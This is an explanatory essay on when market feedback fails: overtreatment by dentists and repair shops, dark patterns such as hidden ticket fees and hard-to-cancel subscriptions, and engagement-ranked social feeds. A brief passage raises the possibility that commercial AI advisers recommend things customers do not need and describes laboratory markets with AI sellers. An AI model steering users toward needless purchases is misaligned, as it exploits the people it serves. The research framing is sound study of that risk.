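Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one patient with the same X-ray to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had a shallow spot of decay, limited to the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines it should not be filled, and four reference dentists agreed. Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Their estimates for the unnecessary work averaged 535 Swiss francs. Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they proposed filling at least 13 different teeth.

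That much disagreement suggests poor diagnosis as well as greed. But dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend fillings. Each extra day's wait for an appointment lowered the chance of a recommendation by more than one percentage point. An empty schedule gives a dentist a reason to create work, although worse dentists may also have emptier schedules. Dentists who displayed their price level, as Swiss rules require, recommended fewer unnecessary fillings.

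On some visits, the patient said he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists would assess it. This made no significant difference overall. When he didn't mention the website, dressing him to look wealthier reduced unnecessary recommendations, the opposite of what one would expect if dentists charged whatever the patient could afford.

A patient who accepted the filling would leave with a sound tooth and no way of knowing that it had been sound before. She might be grateful that the dentist caught the problem early. The filling could also make later decay more likely, but she would have no reason to blame this dentist. (The researchers collected only recommendations, so nobody drilled the test patient's teeth. They also couldn't test for undertreatment, because that would have meant leaving a patient without care he needed.)

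In rural India, patients could observe more of what they were paying for. For *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* (2016), Das, Holla and colleagues sent standardized patients with the symptoms of one of three illnesses to public and private providers. Most of the private providers had no medical qualifications, yet they recommended the correct treatment as often as the public ones did and covered more of the checklist used to assess the consultation. Doctors who worked in both sectors did better on every measure of quality in their private clinics. This comparison is strong evidence for market feedback because the doctors' training was the same in both places.

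A patient can notice some of that effort, such as whether the doctor asks questions and examines her. An earlier version of the study suggests that this may partly explain why fee-charging providers dominate the market (Das and colleagues, 2015). She is less able to judge the medicine. Gottschalk and colleagues note that 70% of the providers in the Indian study gave an unnecessary treatment, and that overtreatment was a serious problem in both sectors. Prices were higher when providers gave the correct treatment, but also when they gave unnecessary ones. If the patient recovers after taking three medicines, she can't tell which of them she needed, so she may reward the provider for all three.

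### Does it help to know more?

Simple knowledge can sometimes protect patients from unnecessary treatment. In audits of Chinese hospitals by Janet Currie and colleagues, actors with flu-like symptoms received antibiotics 64% of the time. When they signalled that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use, this fell to 39%. That knowledge applies to almost anyone with the same symptoms, but a customer would find it harder to look up the fault in a particular computer.

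Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested this with laptops whose memory modules they had pushed slightly out of their slots. The laptops beeped and wouldn't start. A website that interprets such beeps listed a memory problem first and a main board problem second, so a customer who looked it up could easily guess wrong. The researchers emailed repair shops in five German cities. Each shop got one of five messages, and each message went to about 24 shops.

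| What the customer added to the request | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| It may be the memory (correct) | €45 |
| Ask me first if it will cost over €50 | €47 |
| It may be the main board (wrong) | €85 |
| Ask me first if it will cost over €200 | €87 |

The correct guess and the low limit didn't reduce the price, and about a third of the shops given the €50 limit exceeded it. The wrong guess and the high limit roughly doubled the price. One €450 bill accounts for some of that increase, and without it the average after a wrong guess was €67. Honest extra work is unlikely to explain the increase. When the researchers later surveyed 30 repair shops, 28 said the fault was easy to diagnose and 26 said a wrong guess would probably or certainly not lengthen the job.

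### What the ratings detected

Online ratings were more useful than self-diagnosis. After the first experiment, the researchers noticed that shops with more bad reviews had charged more. They predicted the same pattern in Berlin and tested it at all 58 repair shops they found with at least three reviews on Google or Yelp. Every shop fixed the laptop, which needed the same repair each time. Shops with above-median ratings charged €43 on average, and those below the median charged €60. With so few shops, the difference only just reached statistical significance, but it was in the predicted direction.

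This is a puzzle if customers can't recognize overcharging. Two research assistants therefore classified the content of about 3,000 reviews. Staff friendliness and whether the repair worked explained the star ratings best, while price generally mattered less. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that shops that treat customers visibly well also tend to cheat them less in ways they can't see. This could happen if some owners care more about their customers or their reputation.

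Ratings may also have reflected the cheating more directly. Customers see the bill even if they don't know what it should be, and some reviewers will have known what such a repair ought to cost or heard a lower price elsewhere. About a quarter of the reviews called the shop cheap, so the ratings may mostly have identified inexpensive shops. But in the first experiment, the badly rated shops raised their prices most when the customer guessed wrong or named a high limit, which suggests that they were exploiting ignorance as well as charging more in general.

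The link between reviews and prices also depended on the type of review. Yelp's software had set aside 825 of the 1,066 Yelp reviews as less reliable, and these averaged 4.28 stars, versus 3.94 for those it recommended. Shops with more positive recommended reviews charged less, but shops with more positive reviews among those set aside charged more, which may mean some owners were writing or buying their own praise. Positive Google reviews were associated with lower prices despite having no such filter. These estimates come from a model with nine explanatory variables and only 58 shops, so their exact sizes aren't very reliable.

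So a rating can carry information about a credence good even when no single reviewer has detected the fraud. But this relies on traits such as friendliness and honesty that happen to go together, and a seller who learned that friendliness earns stars could become friendlier without becoming more honest. The Berlin result also concerns a simple repair that every shop completed, where cheating showed up as a higher bill. Ratings of individual doctors, whose mistakes are harder to see, did much worse when researchers compared them with clinical records.

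### When customers want the wrong answer

In all these studies the customer would object if she knew the truth, but a driver taking her car for an emissions test often wants the garage to be lenient. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that Californian drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Drivers' choice of firm also depended on how often it failed cars overall. This protects drivers by giving garages a reason not to invent faults to sell repairs, but it also gives garages a reason to pass cars that should fail, which harms everyone who breathes the exhaust.

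Competition can strengthen that second incentive. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied inspection records from New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study infers leniency from pass rates, whereas an undercover driver with a car known to exceed the limits could observe it directly. More accurate ratings would not solve this problem, because the customer knows what she got and is pleased with it, so they would direct more drivers to the most lenient garage.

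### New studies in 2026

A much larger repair study was under way in 2026. In their registration for *Electronics Repair Study*, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2026) plan 720 repairs at 360 shops in 12 European countries, with visits due to end in November. Each shop gets two visits, one from a customer who names the repair she needs and one from a customer who says she has no idea what is wrong. Comparing the shop's two prices separates the extra charge for seeming ignorant from the shop's general price level. In an earlier study in Turkey, the customer who didn't know the fault paid about 44% more.

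In the laboratory markets run by Erlei and by Erlei and Meub, the researchers set up the AI sellers themselves instead of making undercover purchases from existing ones. Their results therefore don't show how often a commercial AI adviser recommends something its customer doesn't need. To measure that, a researcher could give the adviser a case with a settled answer and change only how much the customer seems to know or who is paying, as the teams in Athens and Austria did.

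## Experiments on manipulative design and revenue

A seller can test a sales tactic by randomly assigning visitors to one of two versions of a web page, keeping the product the same, and comparing the revenue. Any difference beyond chance comes from the page, so these experiments measure fairly directly how much revenue a seller can gain by managing buyers' perceptions.

Fees revealed at checkout and false urgency are two of four dark patterns that are especially common in online selling. Both exploit false beliefs. A shopper picks a $100 ticket, believing that is the full price, and when a $15 fee appears at checkout, she would have to start her search again to avoid it. False urgency, such as a countdown that restarts for the next visitor, makes her think she will lose the offer if she waits, so she stops comparing tickets.

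The other two patterns rely mainly on effort. When cancellation is obstructed, the customer knows she wants to leave, but avoiding one more monthly charge doesn't seem worth the trouble. Default enrolment, such as a pre-ticked box or a free trial that turns into a subscription, exploits the small effort of saying no. It also catches people who never noticed there was anything to refuse.

### Mild and aggressive designs

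In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested several of these tactics on large samples of American adults. Participants filled in what looked like a survey about privacy. The researchers then told them they had been signed up for a data protection service, free at first and billed monthly later. The service was fictitious, but participants didn't know that when they decided whether to keep it.

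The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, people could accept, which the page recommended, or look at "other options". Those who chose "other options" had to state that they didn't want to protect their data and then give a reason. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft, each of which people couldn't skip for ten seconds, and a confusingly worded final question.

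About 11% of the control group accepted the service, compared with 26% of participants who saw the mild version and 42% of those who saw the aggressive one. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones. The aggressive version made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey, but the mild one caused no comparable backlash.

The mild design is hard to recognize as manipulative from revenue figures. If everyone who accepted the plain offer would also have accepted the mild one, 56% of the mild version's customers signed up only because of the design. A firm that tried both pages would see sign-ups more than double and no evidence that customers minded, so it would probably conclude that the mild page explained the service better.

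A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction increased sign-ups the most, while messages urging people to act now didn't increase them. The finding about urgency may not apply to concert tickets or hotel rooms, which do sell out. When the page used dark patterns, price made no difference to sign-ups, so a sale at a higher price wasn't stronger evidence that the buyer valued the product, though it usually would be.

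The researchers measured people's mood immediately, before any bill could have arrived. Some customers who accepted calmly might have been furious seven months later.

### Fees at the checkout

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a much larger experiment that the ticket resale site StubHub ran on real purchases. Until August 2015, the site showed the full price of each ticket from the start. For about ten days that month, it randomly assigned half of its several million US visitors to a version that added the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, only at checkout.

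Visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy something, and those who bought spent 5% more, partly because they chose seats nearer the front. Once the fees appeared at checkout, they were 45% less likely than the other group to complete the purchase, but so many more of them had reached checkout that sales still rose. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for cheaper seats.

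The group that saw full prices throughout shows what better-informed customers choose, which can't be learned from ordinary sales figures. Judged against that group, showing the fees late produced extra sales, mostly to people who wouldn't have bought if they had seen the full price throughout. But the extra spending overstates the harm, because the buyers did get to see the show. A buyer who misjudged only the price can't lose more than the fee. For example, someone who thinks a ticket is worth $105 and pays $115 for it loses $10.

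StubHub's retention data did not show late fees driving customers away. Among people who bought during the experiment, those who had seen late fees were 3.3% less likely to leave the site over the next 12 months. Blake and colleagues advise caution about this figure because the late fees changed who became a buyer, and people also learn from a first purchase that the site is reliable. They therefore also compared return rates among users who had logged in before the experiment, whether or not they went on to buy. In that group, the difference was only 0.65% and not statistically significant.

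Customers didn't seem to learn much. Showing fees late raised spending by 15% even among people who had visited the site at least ten times before. After StubHub switched everyone to late fees on September 1, buyers who had already seen them during the experiment spent as much as those seeing them for the first time. Ticket sellers did adapt, listing relatively more front-row seats and setting more round list prices now that buyers saw those prices first.

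Hiding fees doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues cite an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter (2019) that hid a surcharge for 3D films from more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema until checkout. More people started a purchase, but more also dropped out when they saw the total, and sales were the same. A cinema customer usually has one film in mind and can easily judge whether it is worth the total, whereas StubHub's customers had to compare many seats, which was harder without seeing the fees.

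### Why competitors don't expose hidden prices

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why an honest firm can fail to win a rival's customers by advertising the truth, even when advertising is free.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition pushes total income per guest down to $100, so the hotel advertises the room at $80. An honest rival offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the first hotel's charges.

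A guest who hears the warning does better by staying with the first hotel than by switching. She books the $80 room, brings her own phone and takes a taxi instead of parking a rental car. Avoiding the extras adds $10 in money and inconvenience, for a total of $90. The rival has taught the first hotel's guests to avoid the extras but has gained no guests itself. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

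The outcome depends on how many guests are unaware of the extras. If 75% are unaware, the hotel earns an average of $15 per guest from extras and can charge $85 for the room. Unaware guests pay $105 in total, while aware guests pay $85 and spend $10 worth of effort avoiding the extras. The honest hotel, at $100, therefore can't attract the guests who understand its offer. If only 40% are unaware, the room is $92. With the same effort, the total for aware guests is equivalent to $102, so they choose the honest hotel. In general, hidden prices persist when the unaware share exceeds the dollar value of the effort to avoid the extras divided by the extras' price, which here is 10/20, or one half.

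This also makes ratings less useful. The savvy guest has good reason to give the first hotel five stars, because unaware guests pay for her discount. A traveller who follows her recommendation without knowing her tricks will pay more than he would have at the honest hotel.

StubHub's fees work a little differently because buyers can't avoid them. An informed customer finds the same total on a site that adds fees late as on an honest one and has no reason to switch, while an unaware customer goes to the site with the lower list price. StubHub began showing full prices in January 2014 but stopped after about 20 months, while Ticketmaster and other sites added fees at checkout. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since May 2025 requires sellers to show full prices for live-event tickets and short-term lodging, which removes this disadvantage for honest sellers.

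Other economists have been more optimistic. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that manufacturers could profit by advertising a low total cost of ownership, and Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff suggested that some firms with expensive extras are making a mistake, since low prices would earn them a better reputation. Gabaix and Laibson accept that customers learn, citing evidence that people pay fewer bank fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, and firms keep inventing new fees. In one survey they cite, only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the cost of printing when they bought.

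### Shopping agents and complicated prices

Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, tested a possible remedy, software that reads every term and does the sums, in a simulated market with two subscription sellers. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and describes its charges plainly, with the clauses in a different order, or in units that the buyer has to convert. All three descriptions are complete and true, and the choice between them doesn't affect what the customer would pay. The buyer is Qwen3-8B, a small language model, which picks an offer or turns both down.

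One version of the buyer translates each contract into a formula, a calculator works out the totals, and a fixed rule picks the better deal. The other version receives correct totals from a trusted source but makes the final choice itself. When every combination of the sellers' options was equally common, the calculator version chose better and left the customer with more.

Ning then worked out how the sellers would behave if they knew which kind of buyer they faced. The method looks for patterns of behaviour that neither seller could profitably depart from and, among those, takes the one that is worst for the customer. This reversed the ranking:

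| | Buyer with calculator | Buyer given correct totals |
|---|---|---|
| Best option chosen | 84% | 69% |
| Customer's average gain, all offers equally common | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| Customer's average gain after sellers adapt | 32.9 | 53.1 |

The reversal happened because the calculator version made its remaining mistakes where sellers could profit from them. In one pair of contracts, the first service was worth 288 and cost 166.8, for a net value of 121.2, and the second was worth 348 and cost 288, for a net value of 60. The model left charges out of both formulas, so although the calculator's arithmetic was correct, it gave net values of 129 and 162, which made the second service look better.

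Such mistakes make confusing descriptions profitable. A seller with a markup of 4 earned 28.2 by reordering the clauses in its description, but only 17.7 by describing its charges plainly, against a rival that had the same markup and reordered its clauses. When the buyer had the correct totals, a seller with a plain description earned more against the same rival by cutting its markup to zero.

The size and even the direction of the final difference are uncertain. When Ning repeated the whole calculation on resampled sets of contracts, the advantage of supplying correct totals ranged from −13 to 34. The sellers' strategies are also calculated, and real sellers might never find them. Larger current models would probably misread far fewer contracts, and Ning proves that sellers gain nothing from complicating prices if a buyer compares them exactly. But greater accuracy may not be enough unless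 the comparison is exact. With much more room to reason, the model working alone chose correctly 87% of the time on a subset of the contracts, yet in the worst case customers still lost about 4 on average once sellers adapted.

So a shopping agent's score on a fixed set of offers doesn't show how well it will protect its user. A developer would also have to let sellers rewrite their offers in response to the agent, then test it again. Supplying correct totals takes no work in the simulation, but in a real market somebody would have to check them.

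### Subscriptions that are hard to leave

Fees revealed late in checkout affect the purchase itself, while making a subscription hard to cancel earns money every month afterwards. Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers and 200 of them want to leave. If cancelling takes one click, 800 remain. If cancelling is tiresome enough to stop half of those who want to leave, 900 remain. The firm would also keep 900 if cancelling still took one click but it improved the service until only 100 people wanted to leave. Retention is 90% either way, but when cancelling is tiresome, one in nine of the remaining customers is paying for something they have decided they don't want.

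Many subscribers keep paying without considering whether they still want the service. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment card records to study ten popular services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, she may have to enter the new details to keep a subscription, which forces her to think about whether she wants it. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. The economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. These estimates rely on a model of how attentive customers would behave, but the jump in cancellations is hard to explain if all subscribers had been making a fresh choice each month.

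The best-known legal case about such practices concerns Amazon Prime, a paid membership that includes fast delivery and video. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon used confusing pages to enrol millions of people without their consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, the cancellation process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The agency also quoted internal comments, including one that called leading consumers to unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer."

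The case went to a jury trial on September 22, 2025, and settled on the fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had enrolled unintentionally or put off cancelling, so the refunds come to about $43 each. Amazon must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, instead of one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping," and must let people cancel easily by the same method they used to join.

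Because Amazon settled, no jury ruled on the allegations. Amazon said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). Many Prime members clearly value the service, and nothing in the case implies that most of them stayed because cancelling was hard. But the revenue and renewals from those 35 million people would have looked the same in Amazon's accounts as anyone else's.

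The FTC brought the case under existing laws, including the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. Its broader "click-to-cancel" rule would have required sellers in general to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck that rule down in July 2025, days before sellers had to comply, because the agency had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits. A 2023 EU directive requires online sellers, from June 2026, to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract during the cooling-off period. In its 2026 work programme, the European Commission planned to propose a wider Digital Fairness Act, meant to cover dark patterns and subscriptions, in the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree to it.

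### When a profitable design may be innocent

A page can sell more without being manipulative. A countdown to the end of a real sale gives people useful information, and a clearer description may persuade someone who would have missed a product she needed. A firm can test a design by adding the missing facts, such as the full price, the renewal date, or whether the offer will still be there tomorrow. If the extra sales continue, the design probably wasn't relying on buyers' ignorance. StubHub sold less to buyers who saw its fees upfront than to those who saw them late in checkout, while hiding the German cinema's surcharge made no difference to sales.

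Some friction is accidental, because firms often build bad web pages. But accidental friction should appear just as often where it costs the firm money. If signing up is as slow and confusing as cancelling, incompetence is a good explanation. It is a worse explanation if signing up takes one click, or if the firm tests an easier way to cancel, finds that more people leave, and restores the old process.

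Customers also resist manipulative design, sometimes before they buy. In a large experiment at a European newspaper, the economists Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain compared trial subscriptions that renewed automatically with ones that ended unless the reader chose to continue. Automatic renewal reduced take-up of the trial by roughly a quarter or more, apparently because many readers expected to forget to cancel. A newspaper that counted only how many trial readers went on to pay would have missed the people who declined the trial because it renewed automatically.

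Complaints and refunds reach firms too, and they cost money. With random assignment, a firm can use them to learn about the customers that a new design brings in. Suppose, at the sign-up rates from the data protection experiment, that 5% of people who would have accepted the plain offer later ask for a refund, compared with half of those who accepted only because of the mild design. The refund rate would then rise from 5% to about 30%, which any firm would notice. If it stayed at 5% and the added customers used the service as much as the others, that would be decent evidence that they wanted it. A low refund rate alone would be much weaker evidence, since people who have forgotten that they are paying don't ask for their money back.

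## Experiments on social media engagement and user welfare

Most social media is free, and the platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising. That revenue grows with the time people spend, so engagement serves as market feedback, as sales do for a shop. To find out whether that time benefits users, researchers need a measure other than use. They have asked people which posts they wanted to see, paid them to stay off the platforms, and asked how much they would value their friends leaving too.

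### What Twitter's ranking chose

In early 2023, Twitter's main feed ranked tweets by how likely the user was to retweet, reply to or linger on them. Users could switch to a chronological feed, which showed the newest tweets from accounts they followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 American users.

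A browser extension covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets each participant would have seen in the ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They shuffled the two sets and asked the participant about every tweet, including what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological feed reflects the participant's choice of whom to follow, so the comparison shows what the ranking adds to that choice.

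The table gives the ranked feed's difference from the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
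| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of the political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

The researchers expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether a new algorithm brings users back, and pleasant feelings seemed likely to do that. Readers felt a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

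Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also found that engagement rose when they moved users from the chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks in 2023. Yet Milli's participants said they only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

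Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each participant said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and partisan than the ranked feed. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

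This drawback may be avoidable. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, which left many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed contained far fewer of them and no longer showed people more tweets from their own side. Judging by the participants' own answers, this doesn't make the feed worse for them, since it only chooses between tweets they rated equally.

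The audit covered only single moments, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Answering questions about every tweet also takes more thought than scrolling. The third feed had very few tweets to choose from, whereas a platform with thousands might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

### Four weeks without Facebook

People's opinions of single posts don't show whether the whole service is good for them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested the whole service by having people stop using Facebook. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they asked more than 2,700 users how much they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the users who would accept $102 and paid them to deactivate.

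Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly watching television alone and partly with friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 54th, though getting paid may account for a little of the increase. Weeks after they were free to return, they used Facebook roughly a fifth less than the control group and asked for less money to give it up again.

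The lower price casts doubt on the original $100 as a measure of benefit. People may have expected to miss Facebook more than they did, or a month away may have weakened the habit. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics may overstate what consumers gain. But the price fell only modestly. People who had felt somewhat better without Facebook still wanted a good deal of money to stay off it, perhaps for sensible reasons, such as keeping up with relatives, that questions about happiness don't capture.

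A much larger study of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, run with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 election, found smaller benefits. Six weeks off Facebook improved users' emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations more than one week off did. For Instagram, the difference was about 0.04.

### Use that people would rather avoid

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In their experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed a phone app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

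Some participants could use the app to set daily limits that took effect the next day. Access to these limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or about a sixth, over 12 weeks, which suggests that some participants would otherwise have scrolled more than they meant to.

Other participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over roughly three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and in the three weeks after the payments ended they still used 19 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that scrolling is habit-forming, since cutting back reduced people's later desire to scroll.

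The economists also asked how much people valued the bonus itself. Suppose someone expects to cut 20 hours of phone use and collect $50. If she had been using her phone exactly as much as she wanted, the first hour she gives up is worth almost nothing to her and the last is worth $2.50, so she loses about $25 of enjoyment and the bonus is worth the remaining $25. If she would rather have the bonus than $40 in cash, something else must account for the extra $15, and the obvious explanation is that she wants a reason to scroll less.

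The 31% estimate comes from a model that combines these results with people's tendency to underestimate their future use. If it is right, platforms record about 45% more hours than people would choose in advance (100 hours for every 69). The exact figure depends on the model and on the assumption that people judge better when planning ahead than when using their phones. The two-system model of browsing makes the same assumption. The effect of the limits is firmer evidence, because people chose the limits themselves.

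### Nobody wants to leave alone

Even a user with perfect self-control may stay on a platform that makes her worse off, if all her friends are there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked each student how much money she would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much she would need, or would pay, to have the other students at her university deactivate with her. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok by themselves but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves.

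To see how both can be true, let *A* be the value to a user of being on TikTok with everyone else, *B* the value of being the only one off it, and *C* the value of nobody using it. A user who leaves alone loses *A* − *B*, while TikTok's existence is worth *A* − *C* to them. Subtracting the second from the first gives *C* − *B*, the harm of being left out.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone (*A* − *B*) | $59 | $47 |
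| Value of the platform existing (*A* − *C*) | −$28 | −$10 |
| Implied harm of being left out (*C* − *B*) | $87 | $57 |

Students without accounts gave similar answers. They would pay $67 on average for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram.

The usual way to value a free service is to ask how much people would need to be paid to give it up, but this can overstate how much the service benefits them. Here the figure for TikTok is $59, which makes the market look healthy. That figure compares using TikTok with being without it while everyone else still uses it, such as sitting at lunch while others discuss a video, and TikTok itself helps make that experience unpleasant.

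Retention has the same problem, because it rises whether a platform becomes more valuable to its users or makes being off it more painful. Suppose the platform adds something worth $20 to its users, raising *A*. A student now needs $79 to leave on her own, so fewer people leave. Suppose instead that the platform makes absence $20 more painful, perhaps by moving party invitations into the app, which lowers *B*. She again needs $79, and retention improves just as much, but users have gained nothing and students without accounts are worse off.

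These amounts cover four weeks at one university at a time, and students spend an unusual amount of their lives among their peers. Some students may have wanted a month's break from TikTok more than a world without it, and some may simply disapprove of how much their friends scroll. The trap also requires a product whose value depends on who else uses it. Tutoring is slightly like this, because parents may pay for a tutor mainly because their child's classmates have one.

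### Hiding hostile posts

If engagement overstates how much users benefit, a platform that served them better might lose some engagement. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues tested this with an extension that hid hostile posts, as one of them describes on ProMarket, a website published at the University of Chicago. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had the extension installed. For a randomly chosen group of them, it hid any post or comment that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

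These users spent about 9% less time on Facebook and saw and clicked fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other sites, such as Reddit, which gives a platform another reason not to reduce toxic content. The users also wrote less toxic posts, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

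A second experiment, with 4,120 participants, tested whether the drop in use meant that people like toxic posts, as a revealed-preference reading would imply. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. But people can want to see how an argument turns out without being glad to have read it. The researchers measured welfare separately by asking how much money people would want for a future task that involved reading similar posts. The results were mixed, but some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure.

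### Better feeds and the time people spend

An extension can hide a bad post but can't choose a better one to replace it. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment in which researchers built entire feeds for 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each participant saw a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a "diversified" feed. The diversified feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

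Compared with chronological order, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

So a feed doesn't need hostility to be enjoyable. But a company that sells advertising would want to know how much time people spend on the feed, and their enjoyment doesn't show that. The engagement feed also didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so it may have been a weak substitute for systems that large companies have spent years tuning. Bluesky's users lean left and may dislike political fights more or less than other people do.

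Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, measured time spent on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) in a six-month experiment with 9,386 people. An extension applied one of five alternative rankings to each person's feed, or none for the control group. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same while also demoting insults and outrage. A third added news from credible outlets, and the other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to interest both parties.

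Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The increase is tiny, but it means that X's own ranking wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there, so a platform may be able to do some good without losing engagement.

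The new rankings weren't clearly better for the people using them, though. Well-being didn't change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. Lower polarization mainly benefits other people, and users seem to have had a slightly worse experience in exchange for it. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had the best results, reducing polarization without a statistically significant decline in reported experiences.

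The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. It also couldn't change what people posted. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. sued over such designs, saying she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta is responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's owner, Google,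 for the rest.

US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts endlessly. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies' request to set the verdict aside. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that YouTube used "design features that would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction," regardless of what the videos contained. Kuhl also found that Meta had never adequately warned about the harms to minors on Instagram, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents K.G.M.

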